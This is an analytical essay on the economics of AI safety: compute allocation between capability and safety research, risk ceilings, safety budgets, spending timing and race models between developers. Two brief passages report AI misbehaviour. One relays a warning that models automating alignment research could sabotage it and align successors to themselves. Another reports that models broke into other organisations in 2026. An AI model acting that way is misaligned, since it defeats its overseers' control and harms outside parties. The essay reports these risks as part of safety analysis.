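Gan's second question is whether a regulator can enforce a risk ceiling and a deadline together. The ceiling is a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the developer.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be about 57 times this ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. At 2.9 months per halving, that would take 17.2 months even if the developer did nothing but safety research. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 for the delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

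Under the proposed learn-then-replay policy, a developer spends up to a year using all its compute for safety research, then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Because its total compute has grown in the meantime, repeating the path takes a much smaller share of it. If the original share was x₀ and the developer starts τ months late, it needs a share of x₀e^(−Gτ), where G is the continuous monthly growth rate of its compute. Compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late needs one eighth of its compute instead of half. It reaches every capability level exactly a year late and can put the other seven eighths into safety research.

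Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor rule one out. A regulator that can exclude low productivity can use a less demanding policy, with a shorter learning phase and some compute for customers afterwards.

| | Works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level | Works if productivity is at least the assumed level |
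|---|---|---|
| Months of safety research alone | 12 | 7.5 |
| Later share for capability research | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Later share for safety research | 87.5% | 40.1% |
| Later share for customers | 0% | 38.9% |
| Services lost over two years | 100% | 52% |
| Services lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Risk at the assumed productivity | 2% | 8% |

If productivity is only 69 percent of the assumed level, the policy in the first column leaves a risk of 8 percent.

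The five-year losses look small because compute grows so quickly that most of the total comes in the last years. A company following the first policy would serve no customers for 30 months. Gan assumes that its compute would still double every six months, but without revenue it would need somebody else to pay for the chips. That doubling rate is also fast. Gan notes that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure grew at the same rate, quadrupling from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, but Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers. If compute doubled only every two years, a developer starting a year late would need 35 percent of its compute to repeat its path, rather than 12.5 percent.

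The calculation also shows what each of the AI Futures Project's rules leaves uncertain. A risk ceiling sets the level of danger, but the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's ceiling delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Compute floors set the dates but leave the danger uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, floors that slowed development by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer with dangerous models. A lag that caused the same delay would raise it by 16.8 points.

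Gan also adjusts each rule to ten different versions of how safety research might work. The floors lower the probability by 15 to 71 points, while the ceiling's effect ranges from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction. These results favour compute floors as long as nobody knows how productive safety research is, though a well-run ceiling may be the best rule in principle, as the AI Futures Project believes.

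### How developers divide their compute

Nobody outside the companies can observe the three shares directly. Gan compares his baseline with the closest evidence, which is Epoch AI's estimates of how developers spend their compute budgets and the accounts in Anthropic's registration statement.

| Developer and period | Share of compute spending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% on research and development | Epoch AI |
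| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% on research and development | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% on research and development | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% outside paying customers | Registration statement |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% outside paying customers | Registration statement |

In Gan's model, once capability research has more than 64 percent of the compute, any extra compute for safety research should come from capability research, regardless of how much customers could use. He concludes that Anthropic should slow its capability work. But the 73 percent he attributes to capability research also includes safety research, internal use and free users, who are customers for the model's purposes. Anthropic's true share for capability research could therefore be below 64 percent.

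Anthropic's own choices provide a better argument for the same conclusion. The company says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply and that its strategy prioritizes frontier research. Gan infers that it already turns away paying work to keep chips for research. If so, taking more compute from customers would further cut a use that Anthropic already rations. The company's preference for research also reflects the value of staying ahead of rivals, which doesn't necessarily benefit anyone else.

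The only measurement of safety research is much weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic used best-effort labels covering a single week to estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. If research takes half to three quarters of its compute, safety gets 3 to 4.5 percent of the total, slightly less than the 5 percent in Gan's baseline. His best constant schedule would roughly triple or quintuple that. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

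OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Because the pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had in 2023, its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's total had doubled every six months, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 5 percent of the total after one year and just over 1 percent after two.

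OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised 20 percent.

Outsiders would find it difficult to check such a pledge today. Anthropic plans its compute as a whole and doesn't assess it by individual workload, according to the registration statement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires internal controls and outside auditors but doesn't specify how much compute must go to safety research.

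### How the results depend on safety research

Gan tests, under different assumptions, a constant schedule that gives safety research 14.5 percent of compute. He keeps the underlying danger of the models the same, so the risk at full speed also varies with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk at full speed | Risk with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
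| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Early knowledge loses half its effect by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Safety research also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% |
| Danger continues afterwards, at first at a quarter of its final rate | 95.6% | 84.7% |
| Danger continues afterwards, at first at its final rate | 99.98% | 99.3% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, nearly tripling its compute reduces the cumulative hazard by about 12 percent instead of 37. Without a measurement of σ, which sets how productive safety research is, Gan chooses a value at which a year's pause at the very start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. But the AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a risk ceiling, not for an early pause, and expected the ceiling to work partly by slowing the later stages and by making developers withdraw models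 that misbehave. Attributing the whole improvement to early research therefore probably overstates how productive that research is. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the best front-loaded schedule would leave a 58 percent risk instead of 51.

Productivity may also change as the models improve. Developers hope AI models will do much of the safety research themselves (automated alignment research). In Gan's baseline, better models make capability research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. That seems too pessimistic about safety research, because much of it involves writing code and running experiments, as capability research does.

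The best schedule could shift from front-loading safety to moving compute towards it later only if safety research became more than 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff period. Even a tenfold rise in productivity wouldn't guarantee that shift, because less danger would remain by then for the research to prevent.

Gan gets a similar result for a single 12-month pause that moves the compute from capability research to safety research. In the baseline, pausing at the start is best and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. This is still the best time if the productivity of safety research triples by the end. If early knowledge also loses half its effect on the strongest models, the developer should wait until month 9, but waiting lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. Bostrom's case for a late pause therefore holds only if early research becomes outdated or the productivity of safety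 research grows to much more than three times its initial level.

Automated research brings a danger that neither of Gan's papers models. The AI Futures Project warns that sufficiently capable models could sabotage the research and align the next model to themselves instead of to people. It proposes the lag partly to delay the point at which the models doing the research can do this. A developer that saves its safety work for the strongest models may get results faster but have less reason to trust them.

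When Gan tests the case where safety research also advances capability, the risk rises by only 0.6 points. That result depends on the assumption that a chip doing safety research contributes a fifth as much to capability as a chip doing capability research. The true fraction could be much higher if most projects mix safety and capability research, as the AI Futures Project expects, and the risk might then rise by more.

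The probabilities depend even more on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period. Gan justifies this assumption by suggesting that an AI still under control at that point could help align its successors. This would require automated alignment research to succeed at the stage when failure would be worst. If the danger continues, no schedule he considers makes the developer safe, although the threshold for who should pay moves only from 63.5 to about 66 percent.

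The model also assumes that the risk of each step doesn't depend on how fast the developer moves. A year's pause at the start therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the developer returns with more compute and moves through the dangerous levels faster. Gan acknowledges that this result could reverse if going faster made each step more dangerous.

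Both studies are working papers by one economist, Gan. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text, and says he checked all of its output. The threshold is simple enough to check by hand. Gan found the best schedules through numerical searches and doesn't claim to have proved that no better ones exist. A better schedule would lower the risk further, so this is a smaller worry than the value of σ.

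## How much to spend on safety in total, and when outside funders should spend it

Gan's model takes one developer's compute as given and divides it. Economists estimating how much society should spend on safety in total have mostly started from what people pay to avoid other deadly risks.

### From the value of a life to a budget

Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or nearly 120 percent of a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, this is almost 6 percent of GDP a year, and Jones suggests about 5 percent.

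That is the most people should pay, and only if the money removes the whole risk. If it removed a fifth of the risk, the limit would be just over 1 percent of GDP. Jones points out that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

### Adding the effect of the money

To turn this limit into a budget, Jones needs to know how much safety the money buys. In his model, a catastrophe may happen once, T years from now. If society spends a share s of GDP every year until then, the probability of the catastrophe is

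δ(s) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, T is 10 years, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending 10 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, so it removes half of the removable risk, or a quarter of the total, and leaves a risk of 0.75 percent.

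Jones calculates that the best share in this case is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Because the inputs are uncertain, he also runs 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 1, the effectiveness from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

The best safety budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. In 33.1 percent of them, the best budget is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In 65.1 percent, the best budget is at least 1 percent of GDP. These figures exclude future generations. Including as many future people as are alive today raises the average to 18.4 percent.

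### A mismatch in the model

Jones's optimal budgets fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits. In the baseline, people give up 15.8 percent of their income for ten years, or 1.58 years of income, to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a person's remaining life at 180 years of consumption today, or about 122 after ten years of ageing and discounting. The reduction in risk is therefore worth 0.41 years of consumption, and people pay almost four times that. The budgets in his other cases, which each change one assumption, fail the same comparison.

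| Case | Jones's best budget per year | Total cost, in years of income | Value of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 2.32 | 0.98 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 2.08 | 0.75 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 2.02 | 0.69 |
| Equal number of future people included | 29.5% | 2.95 | 1.59 |

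The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The probability formula includes the effect of all ten years of spending, but Jones weighs only one year's lost consumption against the value of a whole life. His opening calculation, which spreads the $100,000 over two decades, doesn't have this problem.

With the full cost included, the best budget in the baseline is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and the best budget reaches 1 percent of GDP at a risk of about 2.6 percent. The 15.8 percent budget is best at a risk of 10 percent. In a rough recalculation over Jones's ranges, some spending is worthwhile in about 15 percent of cases instead of two thirds. That share rises to about half if the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent.

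The case for spending 1 percent of GDP on safety is weaker than Jones suggests if the risk is around 1 percent, but strong if the risk is several times higher. The median AI researcher's estimates of 5 and 10 percent, which specify no date, are above the level at which spending becomes worthwhile. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate of 1 percent by 2030 is below it.

Jones also counts only American lives. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so valuing lives in other countries in proportion to income would make the benefit about four times as large. U.S. spending would then be worthwhile at a risk of about 0.6 percent, and at a 1 percent risk the best budget would be around 5 percent of U.S. GDP.

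### How much risk growth is worth

Jones takes the arrival of advanced AI for granted in that calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones instead asks how much risk society should accept to get it. If AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but may kill everyone at the start, the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

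| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. At 2, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life, and in Jones's calibration the average American is already six sevenths of the way there. The limit applies to each year, so it doesn't restrict the gains from living longer.

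Jones leaves safety spending out of this model, but it would matter a great deal near these limits. If the curvature is 2 and AI has no effect on the death rate, society should refuse an AI with a 10 percent risk but accept it if research lowered the risk to 4 percent.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set a much stricter limit. With a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year, they would accept a risk of at most 0.28 percent. Much of the difference comes from how they value life. Their results are consistent with starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which they treat life as worthless, which makes a year of life worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. Jones uses 6 times, and with his figure their limit would be about 16 percent.

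They also calculate that society should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This assumes a curvature of 1 and consumption growth of 30 percent a year. At that growth rate, the sacrifice delays each standard of living by about seven years. The percentage makes sense for such an economy, but it's a poor guide to what today's economy should spend.

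### Objections to a large budget

The most serious objection is that nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes. Jones assumes a value for the effectiveness of spending and defines it for a sum as large as the whole economy, but a funder with a billion dollars needs to know how much risk the next billion would remove.

At the $3.4 quadrillion value of all American lives, $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the probability of losing them by at least one in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline, it lowers the probability by only about one in 9 million. But in his formula, the thousandth billion is almost as useful as the first. If researchers do the most valuable work first, the first few billion could easily meet the threshold even if spending 1 percent of GDP would not. There is no data to settle whether they would, and the low threshold isn't evidence that a particular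 grant meets it.

The field might also be unable to spend so much money well. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worked on AI alignment worldwide in 2022. If the field were ten times larger now, that budget would be about $78 million per person each year. More of the money could go to compute, security and monitoring than to salaries, but buying more of them helps only if researchers know how to use them. Increasing the budget over several years would give the field time to train people. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips as one way to raise the money.

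Convincing people that the danger is real may not make them want to pay for safety either. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate a person's yearly chance of dying, m, from humanity's yearly chance of extinction, M. A selfish person discounts the future at a rate of about m + M, since either kind of death would stop her from enjoying it. If she cares about her descendants as much as herself, births can make up for individual deaths, but nothing makes up for extinction. Her discount rate is then M if her family stays the same size.

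A benefit 30 years away keeps 74 percent of its value if the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, and 21 percent if the risk is 5 percent. People who learn that the risk is higher therefore have less reason to invest in the distant future, including in preventing extinction.

This effect requires the danger to continue for a long time. Suppose a programme permanently cuts the yearly risk by a tenth, and people discount the future at 2 percent a year for reasons other than this risk. The programme adds the equivalent of 0.2 years of present welfare if the risk is 0.1 percent a year, 1.3 years if it is 2 percent, and 0.8 years if it is 10 percent. The value of prevention rises with the yearly risk until the risk exceeds this discount rate, and then falls. If the danger comes only once, as in Jones's model, removing a given fraction of it is always worth more when the danger is greater. The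 paradox is therefore much more of a problem for people who expect decades of high risk than for those who expect a short dangerous period.

### What funders spend now

Published figures for safety spending cover different things, so their sum wouldn't be meaningful. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2022 estimate by Benjamin Hilton that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund.

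Anthropic's own figures imply a much larger amount. If safety research used 3 to 4.5 percent of its total compute, the company was spending $170 million to $250 million a quarter on safety compute by mid-2026.

| Funder and date | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2020 | About $50 million a year | Work to reduce catastrophic AI risks |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million over five months | Planned grants from one call for proposals |
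| UK AI Security Institute and partners, 2025 | £15 million | One fund for alignment research |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year | Compute for work the company labels as safety research |

The Anthropic estimate combines labels from a single week in September with accounts for an earlier quarter. The accounts include other infrastructure, and the estimate leaves out salaries. Still, one company probably spends more than ten times what Hilton estimated for the whole world in 2020, so his total is out of date. Even the top of the range, $1 billion, is only about a three-hundredth of 1 percent of American GDP ($310 billion), as Jones uses that figure.

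Company spending is a poor substitute for outside funding in some areas. A developer has good reason to pay for research that makes its products more reliable, but less reason to pay for independent checks on its own claims or for work that mainly helps its rivals.

### Spending now or later

A philanthropist can spend money on safety now or invest it and spend more later. Suppose a fund grows by 7 percent a year. Each year there is also a 15 percent chance that the opportunity to use the money ends, perhaps because a catastrophe has happened or AI has advanced so far that outside research no longer makes a difference.

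A dollar kept for a year grows to $1.07, but the funder has only an 85 percent chance of being able to use it. The expected usable amount is therefore 1.07 × 0.85, or about $0.91. Waiting is better only if a dollar's effectiveness rises by more than 1/0.91 − 1, or about 10 percent a year.

The table repeats this calculation for different dates. The last column adds diminishing returns. It assumes that the results of a year's research rise with the square root of spending and that effectiveness otherwise stays the same. The funder should then spend a constant share of its remaining capital each year, equal to 1 − 1.07q², where q is the yearly chance that the opportunity survives.

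| Years until even odds that the opportunity has ended | Yearly rise in effectiveness needed to justify waiting | Share of capital to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 73% |
| 2 | 32% | 47% |
| 4.3 (the invented fund) | 10% | 23% |
| 6 | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | About 0% | 7% |
| 20 | None, even if it falls by 3% | 0.2% |

The forecasts that Growiec and Prettner list for transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work, run from 2027 to 2047. In April 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2032. If the opportunity ends when such AI arrives, a funder that believes the 2032 forecast should spend about 15 percent of its capital a year, while one that believes 2047 should spend almost nothing yet. These spending rates also depend on the 7 percent growth rate. If the fund held shares in AI companies that grew by 30 percent a year, waiting would still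 be better than spending now even with a 15 percent yearly chance that the opportunity ends, unless the effectiveness of spending fell by at least about 10 percent a year. But such shares do best when AI advances quickly, which is also when the opportunity is likely to end soonest.

Earlier research on philanthropy often favoured patience. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes Philip Trammell's finding that, with constant interest rates and diminishing returns, a funder that discounts the future very little can do more good by letting its money grow while less patient funders spend theirs. The argument suits a cause that will still need money in fifty years, but it loses its force if the most important decisions about AI come within ten years.

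Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled that shorter period in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35 percent in some cases. Funders were spending at most 3 percent at the time. In most cases, the model's best schedule did 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest. For the invented fund, 5 percent is the right rate for even odds in about 12 years, and 35 percent is the right rate for even odds in just under 3.

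*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an online analysis of the same problem, gives a lower best spending rate, at or below 5 percent a year even if AI arrives early. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2 percent discount rate, which represents catastrophes from causes other than AI, was far too high. The commenter also found it odd that the heaviest spending came after the most likely arrival date. This can make sense if the field is still growing quickly and AI may well arrive later, but it leaves little money for safety if AI arrives by that date.

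### Which work can wait

A single spending rate doesn't show how much the best time to spend varies between kinds of work. Toby Ord argued in 2014 that early effort is best spent on changing the direction of a field and helping it grow, because the effects of both build up over time. Work on a specific technical problem is often better done later, when researchers can see what the problem looks like. Safety researchers in 2020, for example, could not test their methods on the models that developers use now. Better models may also make later work more effective by helping with the research.

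Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that funders should give extra weight to the possibility that a danger arrives early. Money spent today will make up a small part of all spending on AI safety if AI arrives late, because many more people will have worked on the problem by then, but there will be little other work to rely on if it arrives early. By this argument, a funder with no idea whether AI will arrive in 5 years or 25 should spend more now than a funder certain that it will arrive in 15.

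Long timelines can also be a reason to start early. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives the example of building a community of AI safety researchers in China, which would probably take a long time and so is worth more if AI arrives later. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are worth most if AI arrives soon. A funder that expects AI in twenty years could therefore keep most of its money invested, as the table suggests, while paying now for training and institutions it could not buy quickly later.

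## How competition changes the decision to wait

The developer in the earlier examples could wait as long as it liked without losing the opportunity to invest. A rival can take that opportunity away. Preemption means investing sooner than one otherwise would, for fear that a rival will invest first.

### Going first for fear of going second

The earlier project cost 100 and was best started when its value reached 200. Suppose a second developer could start the same project, and whoever starts second gets nothing. Neither developer can wait for 200, because the other would start at 199. It is then better to start at 198, and so on down to 100, where going first earns no profit. Competition therefore eliminates the value of planning to wait for 200, which was worth 25 to a developer without rivals when the project's value was 100.

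Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that when a technology is uncertain enough, two rivals may both hold back instead of trying to preempt each other. Preemption also has a limit in an ordinary race, since nobody gains by investing below the break-even point. Tan argues that a catastrophe that would strike both rivals removes this limit, so developers deploy systems from which they expect to lose.

### A loss that falls on both

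Two developers can each deploy an AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both developers suffer a loss D. The follower wins nothing in either case. The two positions are worth

Leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Following: −(1 − π)D

The D term is the same in both, so it cancels. A developer prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

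In a hypothetical case, the system has a 60 percent chance of being safe, the prize is 200, the cost is 50 and the shared loss is 1,000. Leading is worth 120 − 400 − 50 = −330, which is 70 better than following, at −400. Each developer therefore deploys if it believes the other is about to, although both would get zero if neither deployed. If the loss were 10,000, leading would be worth −3,930 and following −4,000, so leading would still be better by 70.

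With these numbers, a developer does better by leading than by following once the prize exceeds 83. But deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds 750. For the two developers together, the prize must exceed about 1,417, because each bears the loss of 1,000. Tan calls the range from 83 to 750 the suicide region. This region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because a larger D raises the upper end without changing the lower end.

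Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike survives if its enemy also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant both are to start one. In his AGI race, holding back doesn't offer this protection because the rival will deploy anyway.

### Where the cancellation fails

The algebra is right, but it depends on the strong assumptions that both systems are equally dangerous and that the rival is certain to deploy if the developer waits.

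If the rival's system would be unsafe with probability 30 percent instead of 40, following is worth −300, which is better than the −330 from leading. If both systems are equally dangerous but the rival deploys only with probability q, waiting is worth −400q, which is better than leading when q is below about 82 percent. The table repeats both calculations for other losses.

| Shared loss | Value of leading | Value of following | Following is better if the rival's risk is below | Waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys is below |
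|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −10 | −80 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | −330 | −400 | 33% | 82.5% |
| 10,000 | −3,930 | −4,000 | 39.3% | 98.3% |

The size of the loss matters again in the two right-hand columns. At a loss of 10,000, a developer should let its rival lead if the rival's system is even one percentage point safer, and should wait unless the rival almost certainly won't wait.

Tan considers unequal safety only in the case where a developer believes its own system is the safer one. If the rival's risk were 50 percent, following would be worth −500 and the advantage of leading would grow from 70 to 170. The developer would then deploy even for a prize of zero, to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous system. Tan calls this the saviour's trap and thinks the heads of several AI companies are in it, since they have justified their speed by pointing to less careful competitors. They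 can't all have the safest system. If each developer overrates its own safety, all of them will race harder as the loss grows, but if they judge their safety correctly, not all of them will.

The result is also weaker when the rival is not yet ready, because preemption is a reason to deploy before the rival does, which may be much later than now. Tan lets safety improve with research but compares leading and following at the same moment. If the rival needs four more months and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a month, the risk will fall from 40 to about 33 percent before the rival is ready. A developer that waits and deploys just ahead of its rival then expects −243 instead of −330.

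The invented case is therefore a problem of trust, because waiting is best for both developers if each is confident that the other will wait. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" at Davos in January 2026 when someone asked if he would call for a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. Tan instead assumes that the race is already under way and that the developer can respond to the rival's acceleration but not prevent it.

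He also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of D. But OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the summer of 2026 after their models had broken into other organisations. Those stops lasted weeks and are weak evidence about a race for a decisive prize, though they are hard to reconcile with the idea that bad news has no effect.

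### When each developer can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes trust and observation in its model of the race. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. It keeps earning profits from what it has built, but these shrink if its rival goes further. The hazard depends on the most advanced technology in existence and disappears once both firms have stopped.

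A firm that continues for another moment raises its future profits by some percentage and exposes all of them to the hazard. If its rival's technology stood still, the firm should continue until the hazard exceeds that percentage gain. Once both firms reach this point, each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither goes further. This point is the upper limit on how far the race can go. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced its technology at all.

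In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per period and grows by about half each period, and a firm gains market share by being ahead. The upper limit on how long the firms continue is about 3.5 periods, and both reach it in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot. The cumulative hazard by then is 1.5, which means a 78 percent chance of disaster. If the firms always divided the market equally, they would stop after one period, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Competition greatly increases the risk here, but unlike in Tan's model, a higher hazard limits how long competing firms continue. Doubling the initial hazard halves the upper limit and lowers the chance of disaster at that limit to 63 percent. At four times the original hazard, neither firm starts.

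The result changes if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. In a second example with a constant hazard, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth 1.2, but racing forever can still be an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. When news arrives much faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

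Doubt about the rival does more harm. Suppose that news takes two periods on average and that some firms would never stop. If each firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, both race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may race or stop together. At 50 percent, two willing firms have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever. These thresholds are low because racing in this example carries a 63 percent chance of disaster every period, so a firm has a great deal to gain by stopping in the hope that its rival will too.

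Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms that barely trust each other to stop together. If each thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, they can stop together when news takes three periods to arrive. They cannot when it takes one period, because each firm would rather keep racing briefly and check that the other has stopped. Stopping first is worthwhile only when news takes about half a period or less.

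Firms in this model can't restart development once they stop, whereas OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its September pause. A developer that can restart risks less by stopping, but its rivals have less reason to believe that the stop will last. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem for later work. They also assume that the danger ends when development does, so their model omits the state risk from AI systems already in use.

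### Speed, safety and the number of developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose how to divide limited resources between speed and safety, rather than when to stop. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

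They find that above a critical number of firms, the race becomes so dangerous that a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms keep racing. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, Dziuda explains, much as Tan does, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

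The effect of limiting compute also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it raises the chance of doom only when there are more firms than the critical number. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can increase safety as well as speed. A tax on chips could therefore raise the chance of doom in an industry with two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. Merging developers also has drawbacks, including higher prices and more concentrated power, which have to be weighed against the lower risk of doom.

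They also find that a firm can gain by committing to a slower and safer path, provided its rivals believe the commitment, because they should then slow down too. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. This may explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending heavily on the race, since common rules would relieve pressure that none of them can escape alone.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

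In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds two competitors to the takeoff model he used to divide one developer's compute, to study how much slower developers would go without a race. Each developer chooses a constant share of compute for capability research and puts 5 percent into safety. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize equal to the combined value of the three companies without the prize. Arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

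Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a developer to accept it. Under a common rule that sets the same share for everyone, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset receiving the profits a month later. A racing developer requires about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 again offsets the delayed profits. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds to the shared hazard. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

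| Case | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Same, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
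| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of the total reduction. But if Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two forces multiply each other, so neither order is correct, and the contest's average share across both is 65 percent. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent and the shared hazard matters more.

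The 18 months are an input to the model, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three developers choose to go that fast. The model is better evidence about what would happen if developers raced at that speed than about whether they do.

The 69-month figure calls for even more caution. At a research share of 0.06 percent, a developer has practically stopped to wait for its compute to grow. At Gan's growth rate, its compute increases almost 3,000-fold over the period. The common rule also maximises the developers' joint value and gives no weight to what customers lose by waiting or to the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else. The version with at most 12 months of delay is closer to something a government might try and achieves about 40 percent of the reduction.

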